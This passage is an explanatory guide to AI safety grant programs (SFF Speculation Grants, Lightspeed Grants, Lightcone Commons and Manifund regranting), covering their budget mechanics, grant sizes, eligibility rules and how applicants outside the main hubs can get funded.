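If the evaluators like a project, the Speculation Grant therefore gets money to the project sooner but increases the total only if the Speculator was more generous than the evaluators.

### How a Speculator's budget grows or shrinks

SFF records each Speculation Grant as an impact future, an entry that later raises the Speculator's budget according to how the S-Process values the grant. The Speculator never receives money personally.

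In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the fictional Beta Institute, leaving her $150,000. In the next main round, SFF uses the evaluators' numbers to value the grant. It sets the value of the best dollar Tallinn gives in that round at $1 and measures every other dollar against it. By this measure, Alice's $50,000 grant is worth $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.

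Tallinn then chooses a total amount for renewing the Speculators' budgets. SFF divides it by the combined value of all the Speculation Grants in the round to get a multiplier, which is the same for every grant. In the example, the multiplier is 3:

- Alice's impact future is worth 3 × $33,000 = $99,000.
- Her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

With this multiplier, Alice gains whenever the evaluators value her grant at more than $16,667, a third of its cost. With a multiplier of 1, the same grant would leave her with $183,000, and even a perfect grant would only restore her original budget. Because the total for the round is fixed, Alice also competes with the other Speculators. If their grants do better, the multiplier and her reward both fall.

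If a Speculator is also an evaluator in the main round, SFF removes that person's numbers when it values the grant. SFF also calls the whole procedure non-binding and may change it.

### Whether the incentive helps unknown applicants

The rule rewards a Speculator for choosing projects that later evaluators will value, whether or not anyone else would have found them. Suppose Alice can give $50,000 to a familiar organization that the evaluators will certainly value at $33,000, or to an unknown one that they will value at either $45,000 or nothing. With a multiplier of 3, the familiar organization returns $99,000 to her budget. If the unknown one has a one-in-three chance of the higher valuation, it returns $45,000 on average, less than the $50,000 she gave. It would need a 73% chance to match the familiar one.

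Alice also has to guess what the evaluators will think, which is easier for projects and people they already know. Five of the nine evaluators whom SFF named in 2025 were on its published list of Speculators, so a Speculator may know the evaluators' tastes well. Evaluators also have little time to study a stranger's work. In 2026 SFF told them to expect about 30 hours of work and required them to form opinions on 50 applications. That allows at most 36 minutes for each, before subtracting time for meetings and for skimming about 200 applications, so an applicant whose merits take an hour to understand is at a disadvantage. The evaluator who wrote the critical post spent more than 30 hours but believed they had read no application in full, and reported that evaluators often used AI summaries.

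Other features of the system favor strangers. The S-Process funds projects that have one strong supporter, so a Speculator can gain from an unusual project that most evaluators ignore. A project funded well before the main round also has time to produce something the evaluators can check, such as a paper or a completed course. If a grant fails, the Speculator loses at most the amount granted. The drawback is that the Speculator loses no more on a harmful grant than on a useless one.

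The budget incentive is probably weak. The Speculation Grants in the 2025 list total $7.67 million, far less than the Speculators' combined budget of about $20 million. The list leaves out projects that the main round did not recommend, so actual spending was higher, but many Speculators probably had money left. A Speculator with $400,000 could lose $40,000 on a grant to a stranger and still have $360,000 for other grants. SFF also allows Speculators to fund projects that the evaluators are unlikely to value. Reputation may matter more, since SFF warns that a badly rated grant can hurt both the Speculator and the recipient.

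The incentive probably hurts strangers who ask for large sums with little to show, but does little harm to those who ask for $10,000 or $20,000 early in the cycle. For both groups, getting a Speculator to read the application is likely to be the bigger obstacle.

### The gate to the main round

A Speculation Grant also guarantees that a project is eligible for the main round. An evaluator can admit a project without one, but this is rare. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure covers only applications that reached evaluation, and SFF does not say on its application page how many applicants fail to get a Speculation Grant.

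The requirement is fairly new. In the first half of 2023, only 11 of the 30 projects recommended in the main round had a Speculation Grant, so SFF's figure must refer to later rounds. In 2025, 82 of 88 had one. Grant sizes also changed. The table combines the 2023 and 2025 lists with SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, which covers the program's early grants from 2022.

| List | Speculation Grants | Smallest | Median | Largest |
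|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early grants, from 2022 | 24 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $250,000 |
| Main round, first half of 2023 | 11 | $69,000 | $155,000 | $401,000 |
| Main round, 2025 | 82 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $520,000 |

The mean in 2025 was about $94,000, and 64 of the 82 grants were below $150,000.

Many of the smallest grants seem to have served mainly to give organizations access to larger funding. The Future Society, a policy organization, received a $10,000 Speculation Grant and a total recommendation of $336,000. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, received a $20,000 grant and a total recommendation of $754,000. Neither organization likely depended on the first payment, but without it they would probably have had no access to the rest.

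Projects that get through the gate have good odds. The evaluators considered about 120 proposals in 2025 and recommended 88 grants, or roughly 73%. In 2026 they considered about 200, and the list of grants had 115, or roughly 58%. For a new project, finding one willing Speculator may therefore be harder than convincing the evaluators afterward. The main round was probably easier for strangers to enter before the gate existed, but SFF needed some way to reduce the number of applications, since its evaluators could barely handle the 200 they had in 2026.

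The application form is another barrier. The critical evaluator called it exceptionally long and thought it kept people with promising projects from applying. SFF's software team answered that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete for attention with the serious ones. One commenter on the post found SFF's form much easier than applications to the U.S. National Institutes of Health, which can exceed 100 pages. But a volunteer who wants $10,000 for a local course doesn't have the staff who help university scientists with such forms.

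### How one Speculator looked for applicants

Speculators can also search for projects themselves. In January 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the first Speculators, had a budget of $200,000 and used his blog to find recipients. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, Aaronson (2022) invited readers to suggest charities within a week by writing as little as a paragraph in a public comment or email.

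If Aaronson liked a suggestion, he would promise a specific sum, provided that the charity then submitted SFF's full application, no serious problem emerged, and no other Speculator funded it first. Charities he turned down could still apply to SFF and might find another supporter there. Because the full application came second, an applicant could find out with a single paragraph whether completing it was likely to be worthwhile.

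Aaronson asked for small, little-known charities. His interests included mathematics and science education, endangered species and neglected approaches to climate change. He did not plan to focus on AI risk, because other Speculators already covered it.

The early grants suggest that such personal interests matter. Eight of the 24 went to education, mostly in mathematics. They included $10,000 for the MISE Foundation in Ghana and $30,000 for AddisCoder, which teaches programming to students in Ethiopia. The eight grants total $190,000, close to Aaronson's whole budget. SFF does not say who approved them, but they likely resulted from his call.

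His method would suit small AI safety groups well. It takes the applicant almost no effort, and anyone who sees the post can respond, although most who see it are the Speculator's readers. An applicant today can do something similar by sending a short pitch to one of the six Speculators who publish an email address, ideally one with a known interest in the subject.

### The 2026 round and the grants that SFF did not carry out

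In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, joined Tallinn in funding the main round. Manifund reports that the round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, more than twice the upper end of SFF's $14–28 million estimate. Tallinn is providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The mean grant is about $549,000, so most of this money is in grants far larger than a local group or a single researcher needs. The Freedom Track alone accounted for $31.22 million, although SFF had expected $2–4 million. Applicants would have had little chance of predicting how much money was available for their kind of work.

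The round was also slow and contentious. Applications closed on April 22, and SFF published its recommendations on September 30 and expected to pay the grants by the end of the year. On September 9 Ethan Ashkie, the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. He also said SFC had not carried out some grants that the evaluators wanted to make. SFC does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. The critical evaluator had already complained that new eligibility policies, some of them meant to limit funding for advocacy, wasted evaluators' time and left applicants uncertain.

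SFC asked a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It later said that the panel had no power to approve or veto grants, and that SFC's earlier messages had wrongly suggested it did. Three of the four named members (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had been recommended for SFF grants in 2025. They know the field well, but they were commenting on groups that may compete with them for the same money.

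SFF withdrew another recommendation after announcing it. On October 3 it said that the funders would not pay the rest of a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, because of public statements it found objectionable. It had already paid him a Speculation Grant.

These policies probably pose little risk to a training program or a technical research group, but more to a campaign group. Any small group, though, would be unwise to hire someone based only on a grant recommendation. SFF already warned in its 2025 announcement that it might not complete some grants if they proved difficult or time-consuming to arrange, and a group with no reserves could not cover the salary if the money didn't arrive.

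About $8.8 million of the 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises outside donations. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, for example, had to raise $36,000 by March 31, 2026, to collect the last $36,000 of its $336,000. Applicants who accept a pledge get a boost in the S-Process, but a group far from other donors may want to consider first whether it could raise the matching money.

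### What a foreign group needs to be paid

Aaronson told his readers in 2022 that any charities they suggested had to be registered in the United States or the UK, and that giving elsewhere was apparently possible but difficult. SFF's 2026 rules are broader, allowing it to recommend grants to nonprofits in any country except those considered adversarial to the United States. A nonprofit must have charity status itself or through a host or fiscal sponsor.

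The 2025 list shows several ways to meet this condition:

| Project | Speculation Grant | Total recommended | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA Program | $210,000 | $369,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a U.S. charity |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $30,000 | $336,000 | Impact Academy Limited |
| Amplifying AI Safety | $30,000 | $30,000 | Epistea, a Czech association |
| Stichting Legal Safety Lab | $30,000 | $101,000 | The project itself, a Dutch foundation |

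A sponsor near the project can therefore work as well as an American one. Another option is an equivalency determination, a formal finding that a foreign organization meets the standards of a U.S. public charity. In SFF's 2023 list, AI Safety Support Ltd is the recipient for Holtman Systems Research under this arrangement.

The rules are tighter for companies, which must already be incorporated and have a bank account. SFF normally funds them only in the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia. It may make exceptions elsewhere but can set stricter conditions, such as a stronger commitment to open-source work. By default, all recipients must release the intellectual property they produce with the grant under open licenses.

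SFF funds individuals only if they have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they submit the form. An independent researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw therefore has to find a charity willing to take on the project before any Speculator can consider it, which takes time in addition to the wait for SFF's decision.

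## Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka has built two grant programs that require less of applicants than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has a long application form and requires individuals to find a fiscal sponsor first. Lightspeed Grants held a single round in 2023, and Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026. Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which created both programs and also runs the discussion forum LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Both programs are therefore based in the Bay Area, but both have used an open application form.

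### The plan for Lightspeed Grants

Habryka had made grants for more than five years at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and SFF. He thought applications were needlessly complicated and that months of waiting made it harder to try small experiments. Donors also delayed decisions to see whether someone else would fund a project first.

The application form was meant to take one to two hours, and anyone who tended to put off such forms could join a weekly video call to complete it. Applicants could request between $5,000 and $5 million. Individuals and projects without a charity could apply, and Hack Club Bank would act as fiscal sponsor for successful applicants who needed one. About five evaluators would judge the applications through the S-Process. The budget was $5 million, and Jaan Tallinn was the main funder. The organizers promised answers within 60 days.

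Applicants in a hurry could ask for a decision within 14 days. SFF's Speculators would review these requests and could fund them from their existing budgets. More than 200 people applied for both this fast review and the full round. On July 29, 2023, the organizers told them that the period for fast grants had ended and to expect a decision around August 14, 39 days after the application deadline. Habryka had warned at the start that he might have to reject many people to meet the 14-day limit.

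One applicant, who had proposed monitoring wastewater in Nigeria, heard nothing for months and assumed the answer was no. When the applicant asked about it in a public comment, Habryka found that the decision email had bounced, and apologized. An applicant who had a friend at Lightcone might have found this out in August.

### How large the grants were

The only published list of Lightspeed grants is in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) announcement about its own second round that year. The recommendations on it total $9.62 million, almost twice the planned budget. The list attributes all of it to Tallinn, whom SFF calls the largest funder of the round, so it may leave out money from smaller donors.

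Lightspeed awarded the money in two tranches. The first was $5.67 million for 68 projects, and the second was $3.95 million to increase many of those grants and fund 27 more projects.

For four projects, a larger Speculation Grant replaced some or all of the Lightspeed money. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for Orthogonal, an alignment research group, but a Speculation Grant replaced $55,000 of it. The table shows the amounts first as recommended and then without the $451,000 that Speculation Grants replaced, which removes three projects from the list.

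| | As recommended | Without replaced money |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 95 | 92 |
| Smallest grant | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Lower quartile | $20,000 | $19,650 |
| Median | $54,900 | $53,650 |
| Upper quartile | $126,600 | $126,300 |
| Largest grant | $493,000 | $472,577 |
| Mean | $101,300 | $99,700 |

The replaced money makes little difference to the typical grant. Going by the recommended amounts, 73 of the 95 grants were below $150,000, but the other 22 accounted for 65% of the money. The median grant was about twice the LTFF's median in 2023–24, so Lightspeed was a good source of funding for a year's salary or a year of running a small group.

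Five grants were below $5,000, the minimum request, apparently because the evaluators decided to fund only part of what those applicants asked for. A partial grant is useful if the plan can be scaled down, for example from three workshops to one, but a person who needs a full salary to leave a job may be unable to use it.

### Recipients outside the hubs

The list is a poor guide to where the money went. For 68 of the 95 projects, it gives neither a purpose nor the recipient charity, and refers readers to a future Lightspeed announcement. Many entries consist of a surname and a subject. Some projects were unrelated to AI, including one on vegan nutrition.

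The names of seven recipients do identify them as based in continental Europe or Israel:

| Recipient | Base | Recommended | In the first tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Aachen | Germany | $3,000 | $0 |
| EffiSciences | France | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety | Several European countries | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Effective Altruism Sweden, for a rationality research project | Sweden | $126,600 | $60,600 |
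| Epistea | Czech Republic | $229,000 | $40,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | Czech Republic | $231,500 | $185,500 |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | Israel | $339,900 | $316,900 |

Their recommended grants came to $995,000, about 10% of the total. The true share for projects outside the hubs is probably higher, because some individuals on the list presumably also lived elsewhere.

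ALTER, ACS and Epistea account for 80% of the $995,000, and Epistea was also the charity that received ACS's money. AI Safety Aachen, EffiSciences and ENAIS got $68,000 between them, while three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the best-connected organizations in the field, got $405,000. An open form and a short deadline did not by themselves direct much money to new local groups. The comparison does not show bias, since the Centre's teams may have asked for more and could probably use more.

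### Why a single round is a problem for small groups

The organizers said in 2023 that there would probably be more rounds, and Habryka had planned a separate team of fast grantmakers for the next one, but it never took place. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the launch post for Lightcone Commons explains why. A commenter on the 2023 announcement who thought a second round unlikely cited a prediction market that gave a 30% chance of one before the end of 2024.

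Money is a plausible reason. Habryka wanted to attract new donors and expected more good applications than he could fund, but all the published grants came from Tallinn, who could already give through SFF. Money can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tallinn could have paid for more rounds.

A one-off round suits a project with a natural end, such as a workshop or a six-month study. It is riskier for a group with a room and a part-time organizer, because those costs recur every year. Suppose a group in Warsaw gets $48,000 and spends $4,000 a month. If the next funder takes four months to decide and pay, the group has to apply by the end of the eighth month, with little to show. If it spends $3,000 a month, the money lasts 16 months and the group can apply after a full year. A new group that can't count on renewal should therefore start with a smaller budget than its grant allows.

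### How Lightcone Commons works

Lightcone Commons lets several donors fund projects together through a version of the S-Process. Funders can choose projects themselves or let evaluators direct their money. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if funders with budgets of $1 million and $3 million both want a project to have $100,000, they pay $25,000 and $75,000. If the larger funder wants the project to have $150,000, that funder pays the extra $50,000 alone.

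Unlike SFF, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work it considers charitable, which is the most useful change for a small project without a charity. It can also pay companies and foreign organizations. The main exceptions are Russia and India, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply* warns that sending money to either country is close to impossible.

The form has four required sections, covering the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the practical details. Applicants can answer the first three however they like and edit the answers after submitting them. Funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see the application by default. They may also share it with outside referees or publicly reveal that someone applied. Applicants who could face risks at work or from a government should keep sensitive details out of the form and say that evaluators can ask for them.

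Habryka dropped SFF's usual requirement that a project first win a Speculation Grant, as well as the requirement that every application get a full evaluation. A screening team reads and tags each application when it arrives, but evaluators can ignore anything outside their expertise. An unknown applicant can therefore enter the round more easily, but an evaluator may not read the proposal.

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of each grant, with discounts for those who give large amounts. The platform keeps 3% and the evaluators get 2%, which is $600 and $400 on a $20,000 grant. In the earlier illustration of a grantmaker's costs, the legal check and payment alone came to $800, so larger grants would probably have to subsidize one of this size.

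The evaluators' fee also gives them little financial reason to look for small grants. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to two projects or 50, but 50 projects require much more reading. Still, evaluators explain their choices to funders, who may give more money to evaluators who find good projects that others missed.

The platform also has direct grantors, who can make grants immediately from a budget that a funder has given them. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $30,000. The grantor's budget gets $10,000 back, and the project gets the remaining $20,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 smaller unless a funder chooses to make up some of the loss. As with Speculation Grants, this gives grantors a reason to pick projects that later evaluators will like. Lightcone limited direct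 grants in the first round, but it wants most successful applicants in future rounds to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

### The first round and the next one

The first round closed to applications on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due around October 23. Applicants could expect the money within another month, or later if they lived outside the United States. A group that applied on the deadline would therefore have waited about three months for the money.

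At launch, Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million. Manifund reported that the estimate had risen to about $45 million by November 1 and that 15 evaluators were confirmed. By mid-November the funders had made their decisions, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* linked to a report on what the round had funded. Manifold Markets, a forecasting platform, had already announced a grant of $275,000.

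A total of $45 million would pay for about 440 grants at Lightspeed's mean of $101,300, but only about 80 at the mean of SFF's 2026 round. For anyone who wants $10,000, the number of small grants in the results is therefore a better guide than the total.

Habryka originally planned a round every three months. As of November 1, the second round was due to close in mid-December, with a cutoff three weeks earlier, in late November. Evaluators had to submit recommendations by December 1. In September, Habryka said he hoped to reach monthly rounds in the first quarter of 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks. An application that arrives too late for one round stays in the system for the next, so monthly rounds would greatly shorten the wait after a missed deadline.

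Lightcone Commons has more funders than Lightspeed's published list showed, which makes it less likely to stop after one round, but any funder can leave. At launch, Tallinn's $10 million depended on others contributing the same amount, and Dustin Moskovitz's plan to give $10 million over the first year depended on the first round going well. Funders who have locked in their grants promise to pay within two months, and Lightcone will bar any who don't. This rule protects projects from broken promises but doesn't assure them of a grant next year.

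### What shared applications change for a stranger

For the first round, Lightcone imported recent live applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, and emailed the applicants so they could make edits. It also shares applications with more specialized programs. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applicants to that fund, which is sponsored by the research organization Ought, will also be considered in the standard round.

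The Corrigibility Research Fund, another Lightcone program, pays for work on AI systems that accept correction from people, and has moved its second round to the platform. In its first round, run by email, it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. This suggests that specialized funds on the platform may be a better source of small grants than the standard round.

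Shared applications help people without contacts. They save a volunteer from completing several forms, and they reduce the advantage of people who hear about new funders early. A student in Manila who applied to the LTFF in June 2026 could be considered in a round that didn't exist when they applied, funded by donors they had never heard of. A well-connected researcher would probably have heard about the round from friends.

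The benefit is smaller if the student misses the email about editing the application, as in the Nigerian case in 2023. A proposal written for one funder may also leave out what another wants to know. Anyone with a pending application to another funder should therefore check whether Lightcone has it, and add a budget, a work sample and referees' names if these are missing.

Evaluators have limited time to read imported applications. Lightcone tells new evaluators to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of initial work, plus 20 to 30 hours per round. If an evaluator spent 50 hours reading 500 applications, each would get six minutes. That is enough to recognize a familiar name or a well-known mentor, but rarely enough to judge a local group from what it writes about itself. Evaluators may also recommend people who never applied, which mainly benefits people they have already heard of.

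On balance, sharing applications probably helps applicants whom funders don't know, because many would otherwise have reached only one funder. It helps by giving them more chances to be noticed, so they need to put the main evidence for their work in the first few lines.

### When the same people judge for several programs

In 2023, SFF and Lightspeed ran their rounds at the same time with different evaluators. They had similar applicants and the same main funder, but an applicant to both got two separate judgments. SFF's funders decided second and took the Lightspeed grants into account to avoid paying for the same work twice.

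The separation is weaker in 2026. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, and Caleb Parikh, who advises it, are both evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he is one of the platform's first evaluators and has taken part in SFF four times. Richard Ngo, also an evaluator, has made grants as a Manifund regrantor, including $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains AI safety researchers from more than 26 countries.

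Suppose a good but unusual project has a 20% chance of persuading any one decision-maker. If three programs each have an independent decision-maker, its chance of getting at least one grant is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the same person decides for all three and reaches the same view each time, the chance stays at 20%. Real programs fall between these extremes. Lundin is one of 15 evaluators at Lightcone Commons, so an applicant he turns down at the Transformative AI Fund can still try to persuade the other 14. The overlap matters most to people who would have applied to every program anyway, because they get fewer independent opinions.

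The shared evaluators may also have the same gaps in their knowledge. The launch post of *Lightcone Commons* describes its first seven evaluators by their writing, research or leadership of organizations, and none by work with local groups far from the hubs. Lundin, who joined later, has some relevant experience from Astralis, which funds AI safety work in Asia. But if none of the 15 can tell whether a group in Nairobi is well run, sending its application to more programs with the same evaluators won't help.

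First impressions may also last longer, because evaluators in future rounds will be able to see earlier comments on an applicant if the commenters chose to share them widely. For an applicant the evaluators don't know who has done good work since, a careful positive comment could replace the personal recommendation that other applicants get from friends, but a hasty negative one could count against them round after round.

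The overlap helps funders, who avoid checking the same person several times and can see who else is willing to pay. They can also reduce the shared gaps in knowledge, because Lightcone lets them bring their own evaluators, while Habryka personally selects the rest. A donor who wants to support African or Southeast Asian groups could bring someone who knows those groups, provided the donor has a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the round.

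## Regranting and public proposals at Manifund

Manifund's regranting program goes further than Lightcone Commons by letting a donor give someone who knows a neglected region a budget to spend alone. Manifund is a U.S. charity with the equivalent of about two full-time staff. Austin Chen, previously of Manifold Markets, founded it in 2023.

Projects on Manifund can get funding in two ways. A regrantor can seek out a promising person and offer to fund them, or a project can post a public proposal and wait for regrantors and other donors to respond. A regrantor who finds someone may also ask that person to post a public proposal. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, asked the research organization Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Forethought therefore had an interested donor from the start, whereas most people who post without an invitation don't know whether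 any potential donor will read their proposal.

### From proposal to payment

A typical grant goes through five steps:

1. The applicant posts a proposal that covers the project's goals, its budget, the team's record, other funding and the most likely causes of failure. Applicants can ask for a range. Gavin Leech, for example, wanted between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research.
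2. Regrantors and other donors pledge money. Donors to Manifund's *Falcon Fund*, for instance, get their pledges back if the appeal misses its minimum or Manifund does not approve it.
3. The regrantor publishes the reasons for the grant. A full explanation also covers the regrantor's doubts, how they chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest.
4. Manifund has the recipient sign a grant agreement. When the recipient asks to withdraw the money, staff check that the project is eligible.
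5. Manifund sends the money by bank transfer.

The check in the fourth step is fairly light. Manifund funds charities and individuals, considers companies after due diligence, and rules out political campaigns. It can veto any grant but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgment.

Manifund also handles fiscal sponsorship for the projects its regrantors fund, so individuals don't need to find a sponsor first, unlike at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

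In 2025 Manifund said that, when necessary, it could get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. This doesn't include the time an applicant spends waiting for a regrantor to take an interest, which may be much longer. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* criticizes Manifund on this point, because no one with money is obliged to evaluate a given proposal. The criticism is sound, although the post argues for a rival fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where a manager who didn't fund an application at least had to reject it.

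### How much regrantors give

Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists every grant in the program. The table uses the dashboard as of July 2026. The 2025 cycle ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Its medians are approximate because the dashboard rounds most amounts to the nearest thousand dollars.

| | Whole program | 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $5.1M | $2.0M |
| Grants | 331 | 146 |
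| Projects | 201 | 88 |
| Mean grant | $15,400 | $13,600 |
| Median grant | – | $6,000–6,500 |
| Mean per project | $25,400 | $22,500 |
| Median per project | – | $7,500 |

Manifund says its grants are usually $5,000 to $50,000, but 54 of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were below $5,000. The eight best-funded projects received 56% of the money. Forethought received the most, $365,000 from five regrantors.

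Twenty-two people have served as regrantors, but a few of them make most of the small grants. In the 2025 cycle, Ryan Kidd, who runs the training program MATS, made 38 grants averaging about $5,600, and Chen made 30. Kidd's grants included $502 for travel from China to a conference on controlling AI systems and about $5,000 for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference. These two are realistic options for someone far from the hubs who needs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. An applicant seeking more probably needs a regrantor with a specific interest in the project.

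Of the 88 projects, 63 had only one regrantor. Regrantors sometimes hold back because they expect a colleague to fund the project. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over the research organizations Timaeus and Apollo, because everyone considered them good but nobody was sure whose budget should cover them. An unknown project is less likely to have this problem, since it would be lucky to interest two regrantors.

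Regranting accounts for only part of the money that passes through Manifund. Between January 1 and November 1, 2026, Manifund recorded $7.05 million in donations to about 167 projects, an average of roughly $42,000 per project. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, gave $2.77 million of this in 28 grants. Its average grant on the platform was about $99,000, more than twice the overall average per project. AISTOF has no open application, but Manifund suggests that people who want its support post a public proposal.

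### How Manifund chooses regrantors

Anyone can apply to become a regrantor, and Manifund also invites people. It wants at least one of three qualities, and preferably more:

- Taste is the ability to recognize good people and projects early. Manifund compares it to the skill of an investor in new companies and advises regrantors to judge people more than plans.
- Dealflow often comes from a job in which the regrantor meets promising people, such as managing or mentoring researchers.
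- Hustle means actively looking for grants and following them up. Manifund's ideal is at least five hours a month.

Five hours a month gives regrantors very little time to vet applicants they don't know. It adds up to 75 hours over the 15 months of the 2025 cycle. Manifund (2026) counts 13 regrantors in that cycle, which works out to an average of about 11 grants each, or one for every 6.7 hours, including time spent on proposals they turned down. Regrantors can work this quickly mainly because they already know something about the applicant or the subject.

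Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 in grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they have specialized knowledge or personal contacts that let them notice a few good opportunities. The argument is strongest for grants a regrantor can make from existing knowledge. Once those run out, the regrantor has to look for projects and check them as a professional would, but with less time.

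Manifund also prefers grants that are "local, small & fast". A grant is "local" if the opportunity comes from the regrantor's own network and large funders don't yet know about it, so the recipient could be in Berkeley or Manila. "Small" means that the recipient should have raised less than $1 million. Speed matters most for costs such as travel and computing, when a slower funder would answer too late.

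Who benefits from regranting depends on the networks of the regrantors Manifund chooses. Geographic coverage is one of its criteria for choosing them, and it gives the Bay Area, Washington, London and China as examples. For its 2026 program, Manifund (2026) listed 34 people it would like as regrantors. Only one, a student working at the research center Constellation, appears under the heading for people with interesting networks. Manifund acknowledges that it needs more people who know different countries, fields and age groups.

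Manifund also wants people with earlier successes to get more money to give away. Several of its proposed regrantors are former grantees, and others have made grants for Manifund before. This rewards good judgment but tends to keep money within the networks the program already reaches. Manifund can choose people from outside those networks, and says it has given budgets to some who were promising but less connected. Joel Becker became a regrantor in 2023, before he joined the research organization METR.

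### How regrantors check people they don't know

The published explanations show how regrantors make decisions with only a few hours of work. They often rely on other people's judgment, as the LTFF's managers did. Before giving $40,000 for research on unusual forms of cooperation between AI systems, Thomas Larsen asked several people he trusted about the team and heard only good things. Leech contributed $97,000 to a film about people gradually losing control to AI. He knew the filmmakers' work and could confirm himself that their methods were far cheaper than ordinary film production.

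Becker used a series of grants to learn about an Australian engineer named Sean. Sean had spent four years at a company that grows meat from cells and wanted to move into AI safety. According to Manifund's *3 Months Career Transition into AI Safety Research & Software Engineering*, Becker asked him to post the proposal, so they had been in contact before the first grant. Becker then increased his support in stages:

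| Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $32,000 | A career change, including independent research and conferences in Australia |
| $41,000 | Research on AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| $150,000, in two parts | Bridge funding for Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney |

Before the last grant, Becker could see what the earlier money had produced. Sean had finished one part of the cyber research and dropped another, and Becker was still willing to give more. Becker also wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his opinion. Making grants in stages suits people with a short record, because the regrantor can stop after $32,000 or continue funding them despite a partial failure.

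The group's dependence on one person is a risk. Becker wrote on Manifund's page for Lyptus that he would have considered giving more but had used up his budget. He had asked other funders to consider Lyptus and hoped his public comments would help. The three grants made up almost two-thirds of what he gave in the 2025 cycle, which shows that a regrantor can make an unusually large bet on a group far from the hubs.

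Kidd did less checking when he gave $5,167 to the Sydney AI Safety Hub, a shared office. He regularly saw strong applicants from Australia and thought the country should have such an office. On Manifund, he expressed serious doubt that Sydney had enough talented people or new organizations to fill the office, and said he knew of no dedicated AI safety group at the University of Sydney. Resolving this doubt would have taken many hours, but he paid the full amount anyway because it was small and the organizers needed it to secure the office for the next two months.

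As at the LTFF, an applicant unknown to the regrantors can start with a small request. A reference from someone the regrantor trusts may also help more than another page of argument, though this again favors people with contacts.

### When one person's approval goes wrong

In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, written shortly after he joined Manifund's staff, Richardson (2025) reviewed three grants he particularly liked and three he considered a poor fit for the program. One of the poor fits was a $250,000 grant from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, to a publication his own organization was creating. Manifund allows regrantors to fund their own projects but examines these grants more closely.

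Richardson thought the publication was promising, but argued that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's organization could give to it directly. The advantage of regranting is that a regrantor might find projects the donor would miss. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example because the publication had only just launched.

In another case, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organization, for a confidential test of AI systems' abilities. Richardson worried that the test could help developers make more capable systems, and the public page had too little information to settle the question. A regrantor who acts alone can fund a project that a committee would wrongly reject, but can also miss risks that a committee would have noticed. Manifund's veto is the main safeguard, and it rarely helps if staff defer to the regrantor.

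In the third case, Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy organization. Gleave thought it had done good work in a country with few similar groups, and it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. Richardson was less sure because SaferAI's leaders had little experience for an organization growing so quickly.

Chen noticed that the poor fits tended to be large grants from one very busy person to organizations that already had other funding. For 2025, Manifund planned smaller budgets for more regrantors. Even so, four grants of $100,000 or more accounted for about a quarter of the money in that cycle.

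### Did one grant pay for the whole program?

Manifund defends regranting mainly by pointing to its successes, because it expects a few of them to justify the failures. Its best example is the $143,000 that Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training, received from regrantors in 2023. In Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), it treats the grant as if it had bought shares in a company:

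1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all donors in 2023.
2. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, which Timaeus joined. That is $32 million.
3. $32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53, so each dollar given in 2023 is now "worth" about $53.
4. $143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting.

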